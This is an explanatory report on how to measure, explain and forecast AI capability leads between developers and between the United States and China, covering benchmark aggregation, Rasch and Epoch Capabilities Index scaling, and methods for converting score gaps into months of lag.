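# Who leads in AI capability, why, and for how long: measuring, explaining and forecasting the gaps

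## What a capability lead is and who can hold one

A capability lead in artificial intelligence is the gap between what one actor's best AI system can do and what another's can. People state it as a difference in test scores or as a length of time. The actors are usually companies that build AI models, or the countries where those companies are based. Analysts also compare kinds of model, such as those anyone can download and those customers can only rent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025.

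Governments and companies act on their beliefs about leads. The United States restricts chip exports to China partly to protect its lead. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has argued that American developers can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none of them had a clear answer.

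### Models, compute and release

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how much each part of the calculation counts. One version of Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion weights. The weights are stored in a file, so anyone who copies the file and has the chips to run it has the model.

Training sets a model's weights in two stages. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and a program adjusts the weights to slightly improve later predictions. Post-training turns the result into something useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a check scores the attempt, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Programming suits this method because tests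 can quickly show whether code works. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power will fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while post-training's share will rise from about 5% to 55%.

Computing power, or compute, is the main input. The economist Li Gan, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), includes chips, data centres and electricity in the term. Gan lists three uses for compute: running finished models for customers (inference), research into stronger models, and safety research. All three draw on the same chips, so a developer with many customers has fewer left for research. Analysts measure training compute in arithmetic operations, and Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25. Compute also matters after training, because models tend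 to solve more problems when they work longer on each one.

Algorithmic progress means finding methods that get the same capability from less compute. A developer with three times a rival's compute and methods twice as efficient has six times the rival's effective compute. Methods pass between developers more easily than data centres do, because researchers publish, talk and change jobs.

A developer can release a model in two ways. With a closed release, customers send requests to the developer's servers and never hold the weights. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights. A rival can still learn from a closed model by sending it millions of questions, recording the answers and training another model to imitate them. This is called distillation, and 80,000 Hours, a group that publishes research and podcasts on AI risk, compares it to copying a top student's worked solutions.

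### Leads in score and leads in time

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. The choice of benchmark can decide whether a lead seems to last. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose training budget grows exponentially with one whose budget stays flat, where both benefit from the same improvements in chips and algorithms. On any measure with a ceiling, the gap in score eventually shrinks to nothing because both developers approach the ceiling. On a measure without one, the gap disappears only if scores grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (given some mild conditions on the curve). This is because one logarithm turns two different exponential growth rates into straight lines with different slopes, and a second turns those lines into curves a constant distance apart. If scores grow faster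 than that, the developer with the growing budget stays visibly ahead.

In their example, two software engineers use the same two models, one cheap and one expensive. The first engineer checks a coding agent's work every few hours and cares what share of it is correct. That share cannot exceed 100%, so for this engineer the cheap model becomes as good as the expensive one. The second wants to hand over the longest possible job at a tolerable error rate, and for that engineer the expensive model stays better indefinitely. A claim that a gap "is closing" therefore means little unless we know which measure it uses and whether that measure tracks anything people want.

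A lead measured in time can mean two things. Gan distinguishes calendar lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from catch-up time, the number of months the leader could halt and still be ahead. Epoch AI's seven-month figure is a calendar lag, but Amodei's rule about slowing down depends on catch-up time, and there is no reason to expect the two to match.

### Three comparisons that people run together

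Comparing developers means asking who has built the best model, and the answer can depend on the measure. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks that record which tasks a model gets right, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. On Arena, a site that records people's preferences by having them vote between anonymous answers, Gemini 4 Carbon was first in the week of 16–22 November and Fable 5.2 was seventh, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

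A state's lead is the lead of its best developer, and its other developers may not share it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic above the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index in late November. But on Arena's separate ranking for building web pages, American models took the top eight places, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max came ninth, and no Meta model made the top ten. Alibaba therefore ranked above Meta for that kind of work, even though China trailed the United States.

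Discussions of which country leads also cover things other than capability. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, lists four fronts: the intelligence of the models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic transition. A country can do well on adoption with second-best models, and Brookings, the Washington think tank, describes Chinese policy as aiming at efficiency and adoption more than at the frontier. Qian objects that people treat such strengths as proof that China is catching up at the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but without enough advanced chips it cannot turn the surplus into useful compute. Electricity might help a country gain a capability lead, and adoption might matter more than having one, but neither is itself a capability lead.

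A developer can also lead in the systems that people are able to use. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at carrying out a cyberattack, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners, while OpenAI offered a version of GPT-5.5 to the public. Anthropic therefore led in that skill as a developer, but OpenAI led in what ordinary customers could get, although it set its public version to refuse worrying cyber requests. This split has since become routine. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, sold only to verified organisations, so the level of capability a single developer provides now depends on the customer.

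Comparisons between open-weight and closed systems are especially easy to confuse with comparisons between China and the United States, because most leading Chinese developers have released their weights and most leading American ones have not. Epoch AI measures the two gaps separately. Some models break the pattern, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is American and open, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which is Chinese and closed. China trails in the comparison between countries, but CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that a growing number of American companies rely on Chinese open-weight models, so a count of American AI adoption partly counts Chinese systems.

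### Two kinds of explanation

A lead may have an artefact explanation or a structural one. On an artefact explanation, the leader is ahead because it has something rivals lack, such as a set of weights, an algorithm or a chip design, and the lead ends once rivals copy it. On a structural explanation, the leader is ahead because its compute, money, organisation or surrounding institutions give it a lasting capacity to make such things. Rivals can then copy each product and still be behind when the next one arrives.

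The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the typical leading model keeps its place on Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, which suggests that a lead belongs to a particular model and lasts only until rivals match it. But every model at the front of that index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, so there may also be a structural lead.

Gan's model, built to study an agreement to pause AI development, gives a way to state the difference exactly. The follower advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and through diffusion from the leader, which closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap each month. The leader advances at speed *v*. With these speeds constant, the gap moves toward

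(*v* − *a*) / *δ*

and stays there. If both sides do research equally fast, the resting gap is zero and any head start melts away. That is the artefact case. If the leader's research is faster, copying alone never closes the gap. Say the leader's own research gains it one point a month more than the follower's does, and copying closes a tenth of the gap each month. The follower settles ten points behind. Gan's own parameter values describe a scenario and measure nothing, but the algebra does not depend on them.

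The gap also settles at ten points if the leader's advantage is two points a month and copying closes a fifth of the gap each month. A steady gap therefore doesn't show whether the advantage is small and copying is slow, or the advantage is large and copying is fast. An observer can distinguish these cases only when the gap changes.

| What happens | If the lead rests on an artefact | If the lead rests on structural factors |
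|---|---|---|
| Rivals obtain the leader's weights or method | The lead ends and does not return | The gap narrows, then reopens with the leader's next models |
| Rivals lose the ability to copy | The gap holds until they discover the thing themselves | The gap keeps widening |
| The leader halts | The follower draws level in no more time than it now trails | A follower that kept pace by copying needs longer than it now trails |
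| Several generations of models go by | The lead passes to whoever finds the next thing | The same actors keep returning to the front |
| Somebody tries to predict the next leader | Possession of today's best model or secret is the best guide | Compute, capital and organisation are better guides |

When a leader halts, a follower that relied on copying slows down as it catches up, because there is less left to copy and eventually it has only its own slow research to close the gap. In Gan's formula, a follower that kept pace with the leader while getting four fifths of its speed from diffusion needs about twice its calendar lag to catch up after the leader halts.

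Anthropic argues that more compute allows more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and that the advantage compounds "into a durable lead in AI itself". The company sells frontier models and campaigns for export controls on its Chinese competitors, so it has an interest in this conclusion. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes that such a lead is durable. It argues that the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure, and $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 to China's $9.3 billion, but still had not opened a lasting gap. Its explanation is that AI spreads through many channels. This is good evidence against a lead that grows without limit, but weaker evidence against structural explanations in general, since a large advantage combined with fast copying would also produce a modest gap.

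Direct tests are scarce. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) examined whether a developer's next model is stronger in a skill when its rivals are already strong in it, controlling for how good the developer's previous model was. Widespread copying should produce a positive relation. The estimate was −0.078 with a standard error of 0.116, which shows no sign of a positive relation but doesn't rule out a modest one. The regression also removes any improvement shared by all developers in the same quarter, which may include some copying.

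ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* asks how far behind Chinese developers would be if they could not benefit from following the leader. The article calls this "drafting", after the cyclist who saves effort by riding behind another. Drafting includes distillation, reuse of efficiency gains that American developers have already proven, training materials that get cheaper after a few months, published ideas and theft. If a follower fell steadily further behind without drafting, that would show that the lead was structural and that drafting had been hiding its size.

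Events in late 2026 come close to running the experiment, except that two things changed at once. American developers have hardened their models against distillation, and Washington has tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, Tom's Hardware reports. Less distillation means less copying, and fewer chips weaken the follower's own research, so if the gap widens, both changes will have contributed.

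Some things could fall under either explanation, depending on how long they take to copy compared with how fast the frontier moves. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and 80,000 Hours notes that the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. These machines are artefacts, but if copying one takes many years and a new generation of models takes months, the machine acts as a structural factor in any forecast about the next few generations.

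### The order of work

Measurement has to come first, because a gap that would disappear on a different benchmark doesn't need explaining. It means putting models on a common scale and then converting scores into months. The scores then need correcting, since public scores leave out withheld models and don't account for differences in how testers ran each system. The next step is to explain the gaps, test the explanation against the predictions above, and then check it against how long leads in older technologies lasted once rivals began to copy. The forecast depends on the explanation, because copying should end an artefact lead, whereas a structural lead should last as long as its causes do. The last step is to judge the consequences, including whether any lead could grow into what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to dominate the world.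 *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that gaining such an advantage may take a substantial lead.

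## Putting models on a common scale

Comparing two models by their average benchmark scores can be misleading if one of them is missing a score. CAISI (2026), an evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, provides an example. It compares DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, with three American models on nine benchmarks. V4 Pro averages 72.1%, slightly below the 72.8% of GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. But GPT-5.4 mini has no score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that is among the hardest of the nine. On the eight tests that both models took, V4 Pro leads by 75.4% to 72.8%.

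A table of models' benchmark scores normally has empty cells. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible number.

Each benchmark also can separate models only within a limited range of ability. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-2 and its predecessor would both get 0% on the very hard problems of FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better. At the other end, all four models in CAISI's table score at least 90% on each of its three mathematics contests, so a third of a plain average comes from tests that hardly separate them.

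The meaning of a percentage point depends on how high the scores are. GPT-5.5 beats V4 Pro by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2 (79% to 46%) and by three points on the SMT 2025 mathematics contest (99% to 96%). On the contest, V4 Pro makes four times as many mistakes. In odds, meaning successes per failure, GPT-5.5 leads by a factor of 4.4 on ARC-AGI-2 and 4.1 on the contest, so the two gaps are about the same size. Rounding matters a lot near 100%, though. If the 99% were really 98.5%, the second factor would fall to 2.7.

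### From odds to a score

Exam boards have a similar problem when students take different tests. Item response theory (IRT) deals with it by estimating every test-taker's ability and every question's difficulty at the same time, based on which test-takers solved which questions. CAISI uses the simplest version, the one-parameter, or Rasch, model.

The model starts from odds. Suppose an AI model's odds of solving a task equal its strength *a* divided by the task's hardness *d*:

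*p* / (1 − *p*) = *a* / *d*

If one model has twice the strength of another, its odds are twice as good on every task, because the hardness cancels when we divide one model's odds by the other's. Psychometricians call this property specific objectivity, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, lists it among the reasons for the Rasch model's special status. Now take logarithms, writing *θ* for the logarithm of *a* and *δ* for the logarithm of *d*. The log of the odds is *θ* − *δ*, and solving for *p* gives

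*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the probability that the model solves the task, *θ* is the model's ability, and *δ* is the task's difficulty on the same scale. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time.

CAISI estimates *θ* and *δ* from a grid with a row for each model and a column for each task, choosing the values that best fit the recorded successes and failures. A task that only strong models solve gets a high *δ*, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high *θ*. Adding five to every *θ* and every *δ* changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary and only differences between values are meaningful.

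### What 460 points mean

CAISI stretches its scale so that 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scores 1260 and V4 Pro 800. The gap of 460 points is therefore an odds ratio of

3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, its odds are 4 to 1. Dividing 4 by 12.5 gives odds of 0.32 to 1 for V4 Pro, which is a success rate of 0.32 / 1.32, or about 24%.

The same 460-point gap implies quite different success rates on other tasks. On tasks where GPT-5.5 succeeds 99% of the time, V4 Pro should succeed 89% of the time. V4 Pro's expected success rate falls to about 7% on tasks where GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time, and to less than 1% on tasks where GPT-5.5 succeeds 10% of the time.

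CAISI gives each of the two scores a 95% margin of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap is 460 ± 40 points and the odds ratio lies between about 10 and 16. V4 Pro's 51-point advantage over GPT-5.4 mini has a margin of about 54 points, so the true difference could easily be zero.

The highest odds ratio on any benchmark in the table is about 5, far below 12.5, if we exclude one contest where GPT-5.5 scored 100% and the ratio has no finite value. This is partly because a benchmark mixes easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose GPT-5.5 solves half the tasks 99% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, and the odds ratio on every task is 12.5. GPT-5.5 would then average 74.5% and V4 Pro 48%, an odds ratio of only about 3. CAISI avoids this compression by fitting individual tasks. Mixing is a less convincing explanation for why the ratio is 5 on the cybersecurity test and 1 on one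 of the mathematics contests, where both models scored 96%. The 24% describes V4 Pro on a roughly average task, and the model probably does better than that in mathematics and worse in cybersecurity.

### A slope for each benchmark

Epoch AI often has only a model's average on a benchmark, without the results on single tasks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore treats a whole benchmark as one item and gives it an extra parameter. The equation in Ho and colleagues is

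score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 2.8 units of log odds, so it takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains the trade-off behind such differences. Questions of similar difficulty make a benchmark very sensitive over a narrow range, while questions of varied difficulty cover a wide range but leave few questions, and so more noise, at each level.

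The odds ratio for a given ECI gap therefore depends on the benchmark. A ten-point gap multiplies the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

Missing scores are not a problem in principle, because the fit uses whichever scores exist. Two models that were never run on the same test can still be compared through other models with scores on overlapping tests. However, Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model, because scores near the floor or ceiling give little information about a model's capability.

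Adding the slope makes the size of a unit arbitrary as well as the zero, because doubling every *C* and *D* while halving every *α* changes no prediction. Epoch fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius fixed a temperature scale with freezing and boiling water. Every other score is relative to those two and can shift when new results come in. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now draws on 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the original paper and employs two of its five authors, but the index belongs to Epoch.

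The table puts the plain averages beside the two fitted scales. CAISI's margins are 95% intervals and Epoch AI's are 90%.

| Model | Plain average of available scores | CAISI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 1260 ± 28 | 158.7 (156.4–161.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.9% | 999 ± 27 | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1% | 800 ± 28 | 149.2 (147.5–151.2) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 72.8% (eight tests) | 749 ± 46 | 149.3 (147.8–151.0) |

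CAISI and Epoch agree that GPT-5.5 leads, that Opus 4.6 comes next and that the other two are roughly level. They disagree about the spacing. Opus 4.6 is 43% of the way from V4 Pro to GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale and 61% of the way on Epoch's.

The fitting doesn't make the ECI neutral between benchmarks. Ho and colleagues admit that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight. The newest benchmarks matter most for separating the leaders, but few models have yet done well on them, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how difficult they are.

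### Hand-set weights and votes

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average, and its makers choose the weights. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) objects that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight, and that the index does not account for how difficult each benchmark is.

CAISI's nine results show how much the weighting of benchmarks can change a comparison between models. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 14 percentage points if each benchmark counts equally, and by 20 if each of CAISI's five domains counts equally. An index of only the five science and mathematics tests would put V4 Pro ahead of Opus 4.6, by 90.6% to 88.8%.

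Still, a company that wants a coding agent has good reason to prefer an index that gives coding agents heavy weight. scaling01 accepts that the Artificial Analysis rankings match users' experience well and calls the index a measure of "everyday usefulness". The index also tracks the ECI closely once we allow for the index's ceiling of 100. scaling01 used the Artificial Analysis score of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, to estimate its ECI at 158.3. Epoch AI later put it at 157.3. The ranks differ more than the scores. Kimi K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index at release, while Epoch ranks it below seven models that were available at the time, several of them versions of GPT-5.

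Arena needs no answer key. A statistical model due to Bradley and Terry converts its users' votes between pairs of answers into ratings. The probability that one model beats another is σ(*β*₁ − *β*₂), where each *β* is a model's rating. This is the Rasch equation with a rival in place of the task. Arena prints its ratings on the Elo scale familiar from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. (CAISI also labels its scores "Elo", and its 400 points mean 9 to 1, but its models never meet head to head.)

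Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, uses Arena ratings to compare American and Chinese models. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. A model rated 1500 should win about 57% of the votes against one rated 1450. Calling this a 3% lead is meaningless, because Arena could subtract 1000 from every rating and make it an 11% lead without any change in the votes.

Votes are good for measuring what people like on the questions they actually ask, and voters can keep bringing new ones. Votes are worse for measuring ability at the frontier, because a voter who can't check a proof can only judge how convincing it looks. scaling01 notes that Kimi K3 beat every other model on Arena's web-page ranking, including Claude Fable 5, which scores about five points higher on the ECI. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the ECI leaves out such rankings because it needs scores between 0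 and 1.

### Whether one number is enough

CAISI's and Epoch's statistical models both imply that an AI model with a higher score has the better chance on every test. CAISI's own results don't quite match this. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of V4 Pro, which should give it three times the odds of success on every test, yet V4 Pro scored higher on FrontierScience, a test of olympiad and research-level science, and on all three mathematics contests. Each difference is small enough to be luck, but all four favor V4 Pro.

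Researchers usually look for this problem in the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores. The residuals would be noise if one number were enough, but models with uneven profiles will keep beating their predictions on the same kinds of test. Ho and colleagues found such a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software bugs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short.

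These are exceptions to a decent fit. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number explains 81% of the variance on average. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* instead used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation. The first component explained about half the variance and had a positive weight on every benchmark listed. The second, which was only borderline significant, had positive weights on long practical tasks and negative weights on vision and mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models.

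Epoch AI also compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. It warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures, because almost any test will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one. The correlation is probably lower among models released within months of each other, which are usually the ones compared when measuring a lead.

Results on individual questions allow a stricter test of the assumption. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures of ability, using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard of open models. On answers held back from the fitting, a single general factor scored 0.90 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised the score to 0.95, so the general factor is real but incomplete. Under all six structures, answers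 to some questions also stayed correlated after accounting for ability. IRT normally treats each answer as separate evidence, so overlapping questions make its margins of error too narrow, and this may affect margins like CAISI's ± 28.

An obvious remedy is to give each model more than one number. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, scores each model on four abilities: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicted left-out scores better than a single axis did, by a margin about thirty times its uncertainty. Some of that gain presumably comes from including human test-takers, since most people find the abstract puzzles easy and the science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the reverse. However, the data barely support four axes. Only 6% of the grid has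 scores, and repeated runs found different axes until the lab added assumptions. One was that each new release in a family probably improves on the last, which is awkward to assume in an index meant to measure progress.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* offers a simpler remedy, with separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160, but worse in other domains. The scaling makes scores in all domains rise at the same overall pace, so readers can use them to identify a model that is unusually strong in one domain, but not to tell whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in software.

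We don't yet know why one number works as well as it does. Epoch AI's essay on Claudiness describes two possibilities. A single underlying ability may lift every score, or developers may be working on each skill separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, though the essay treats Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the second. If the second is right, a lead on a general index is made up of smaller leads that the developer paid for separately. A follower with less money could then choose to match the leader on some skills and stay behind on the rest.

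### Who chose the tests

Because models have uneven profiles, the choice of tests matters, and CAISI's choice can be criticized. It gives cybersecurity and abstract reasoning a fifth of the weight each, but its nine-benchmark table has only one test for each. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 39 points on the cybersecurity test and 33 on the abstract reasoning test. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's cybersecurity result from a subset of the tasks. It built both that test and PortBench, a programming test on which V4 Pro trails by 34 points and whose tasks outsiders cannot inspect. scaling01's complaint about Artificial Analysis, that people shouldn't select benchmarks or weights by hand, applies here too. Other choices are reasonable. Epoch AI's general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and V4 Pro looks roughly level with leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected.

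CAISI answers that it committed to the whole suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on results. That rules out choosing tests because V4 Pro had failed them, but it doesn't settle whether cybersecurity deserves a fifth of the weight, since an evaluator can commit in advance to a lopsided suite. Keeping PortBench private has a drawback, but it also prevents developers from training on its tasks.

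Epoch's index (the ECI) supports CAISI's result better than CAISI's own procedure does. CAISI found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, and the ECI, which uses a different mix of benchmarks and hardly any cybersecurity, scores them 149.2 and 150. As in CAISI's evaluation, Opus 4.6 is ahead of V4 Pro on the ECI, where their intervals don't overlap.

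## Converting scores into months

Converting a score into time means finding when the leader had the follower's current score. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, similar to GPT-5, released in August 2025, so DeepSeek reached that level about eight and a half months after OpenAI. CAISI also fitted lines through each country's leading models and estimated a lag of about eight months.

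The time since that date is the backward-looking gap, which Gan calls calendar lag. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present score. scaling01 warns that the second is a forecast, which depends on assumptions about the follower's compute, talent and rate of improvement. If both sides advance at a steady pace, then

backward-looking gap = score gap / leader's pace

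forward-looking gap = score gap / follower's pace

A gap in points can be converted into months by looking back to when the leader had the follower's current score, or forward to when the follower would reach the leader's current score. The two results are equal only if both improve at the same pace. If the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower gains 10, a gap of eight points is about seven months looking back and nearly ten looking forward.

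The amount of time a point represents also depends on the leader's pace. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that pace, one point equals about 26 days. Non-reasoning models improved by six points a year, so at their pace one point equals two months.

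### Brackets and trend lines

In practice, progress comes in steps because developers release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score almost never equals an earlier leader's. Two methods can still estimate the gap in months.

The first way to convert a score gap into months is to bracket the follower between two dated frontier models. The last frontier model that the follower beats gives the longer estimate of the lag, and the first one that beats the follower gives the shorter. The second way is to fit a trend line to each side's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines.

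A bracket needs no assumption about the shape of progress, and anyone can check it with a list of scores and dates. But it depends on only three models, so one unusual release can move it by months. Trend lines average over many releases and show whether the gap is growing. scaling01 prefers them for those reasons, but concedes that they depend on the choice of curve and can hide a sudden change of pace.

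### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, before Epoch had scored it. scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 from the benchmark results available that week, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That put Kimi K3 just above GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI had released on 5 February, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Kimi K3 came out 5.3 months after the first and 4.4 months after the second, so the gap was between those two figures. Interpolating between the two models' scores gives almost 5.3 months, because Kimi K3 scored so close to GPT-5.3 Codex. scaling01's trend lines give a gap of 6.1 months.

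Epoch AI later scored Kimi K3 at 157.3, which is 1.8 points above scaling01's preliminary 155.5 and within that estimate's interval. The bracket stays the same, because Kimi K3 still falls between GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) in Epoch's revised scores, but the interpolated lag drops to 4.9 months. Looking up scaling01's 155.5 in Epoch's newer table would mix two editions of the index. It would wrongly place Kimi K3 between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex and give a bracket of 5.3 to 7.1 months.

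The trend gap is less stable. Epoch's trend line for frontier models, all of them American, passed Kimi K3's score of 157.3 around 10 February, about 5.1 months before K3 came out. The gap is larger when the American line is compared with a Chinese trend line instead of a single model. Twelve models in Epoch's table set a new Chinese record between January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and July 2026. A straight line through their scores rises by about 11 points a year, and in mid-July it is nearly eight months behind the American line.

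The same table therefore gives a gap of about five months for Kimi K3 and about eight months for the Chinese trend, which Kimi K3 exceeds by three points. The Chinese record rose by nine points between late January and mid-July 2026, a pace of nearly 20 points a year, but a straight line fitted to eighteen months of data hides most of that acceleration. The bracket's five-month estimate is better if the faster pace was real, while the trend's eight-month estimate is better if Kimi K3 was an outlier.

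The bracket also looks more precise than it is, because its width reflects the spacing of OpenAI's releases and not the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score. Epoch's 90% interval for that score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Epoch's frontier line passed the lower value in early December 2025 and the upper one in mid-April 2026, so uncertainty in the score alone gives a range of about three to seven months for the lag.

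Kimi K3 looks much closer on the Artificial Analysis index. The models ranked on either side of it, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, came out 37 and 49 days earlier, so scaling01's bracket is only 1.2 to 1.6 months. The trend gap on that index is 2.9 months. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap even smaller, at a couple of weeks, citing Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that the model had overturned the conventional estimate of six to eight months. His argument has some support in Artificial Analysis's ranking but little in the ECI, even with Epoch's higher score.

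### The forward-looking gap to Mythos

To estimate the forward-looking gap, scaling01 asked when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview, the first version of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Mythos Preview had no ECI score, so scaling01 converted its score on Anthropic's own version of the index to an ECI score of 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, eleven months after the announcement. The 90% band around the line runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027, or 8.7 to 14.4 months after the announcement.

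These eleven months start in April, before Kimi K3 existed. Counted from Kimi K3's release, the follower still needs a little under eight months. The eleven months are the backward-looking gap that China would have on the day it reached Mythos's level. They exceed the six months of the trend gap partly because Mythos was ahead of Epoch's frontier line, which doesn't reach 161 until mid-May.

The band is also too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in Mythos's score of 161. The interval for that score is eight points wide, which corresponds to about five months of progress even at the fast Chinese pace of early 2026.

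The eleven-month figure also conflicts with the lines scaling01 fitted to single companies, which have Moonshot reaching 161 on 23 December 2026 and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) on 31 December, both less than nine months after Mythos. China can't reach 161 later than its fastest developer, so the national line and the company lines can't both be right. The company lines may be too steep, since scaling01 chose the two fastest-growing Chinese developers and admits that their bets may simply have paid off. The national line may be too shallow, because Kimi K3 sits above it.

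These dates are projected from past trends, so they assume that American developers will keep advancing and that Chinese developers will keep learning from them. They are therefore not catch-up times in Gan's sense, which assumes that the leader stops.

### Eight points and four months

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight ECI points and four months since January. These figures seem inconsistent, because at 14 points a year, eight points should take seven months. Epoch compares the eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

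The explanation is in how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test significance, it resamples the benchmark scores with replacement many times and refits the whole index each time. An open model counts as level with an earlier leader if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these refits, even if it loses in the other 95%.

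Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model on 28 May, shows how much this can matter. It scored 151.6 in the edition of the index that Epoch used. Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) was the first model to exceed that score, on 18 November 2025, so by the scores alone the lag on 28 May was 6.3 months. If Kimi K2.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro and December's GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) in slightly more than 5% of the refits, but did not do so against the models of 5 February, the lag would be only 3.7 months.

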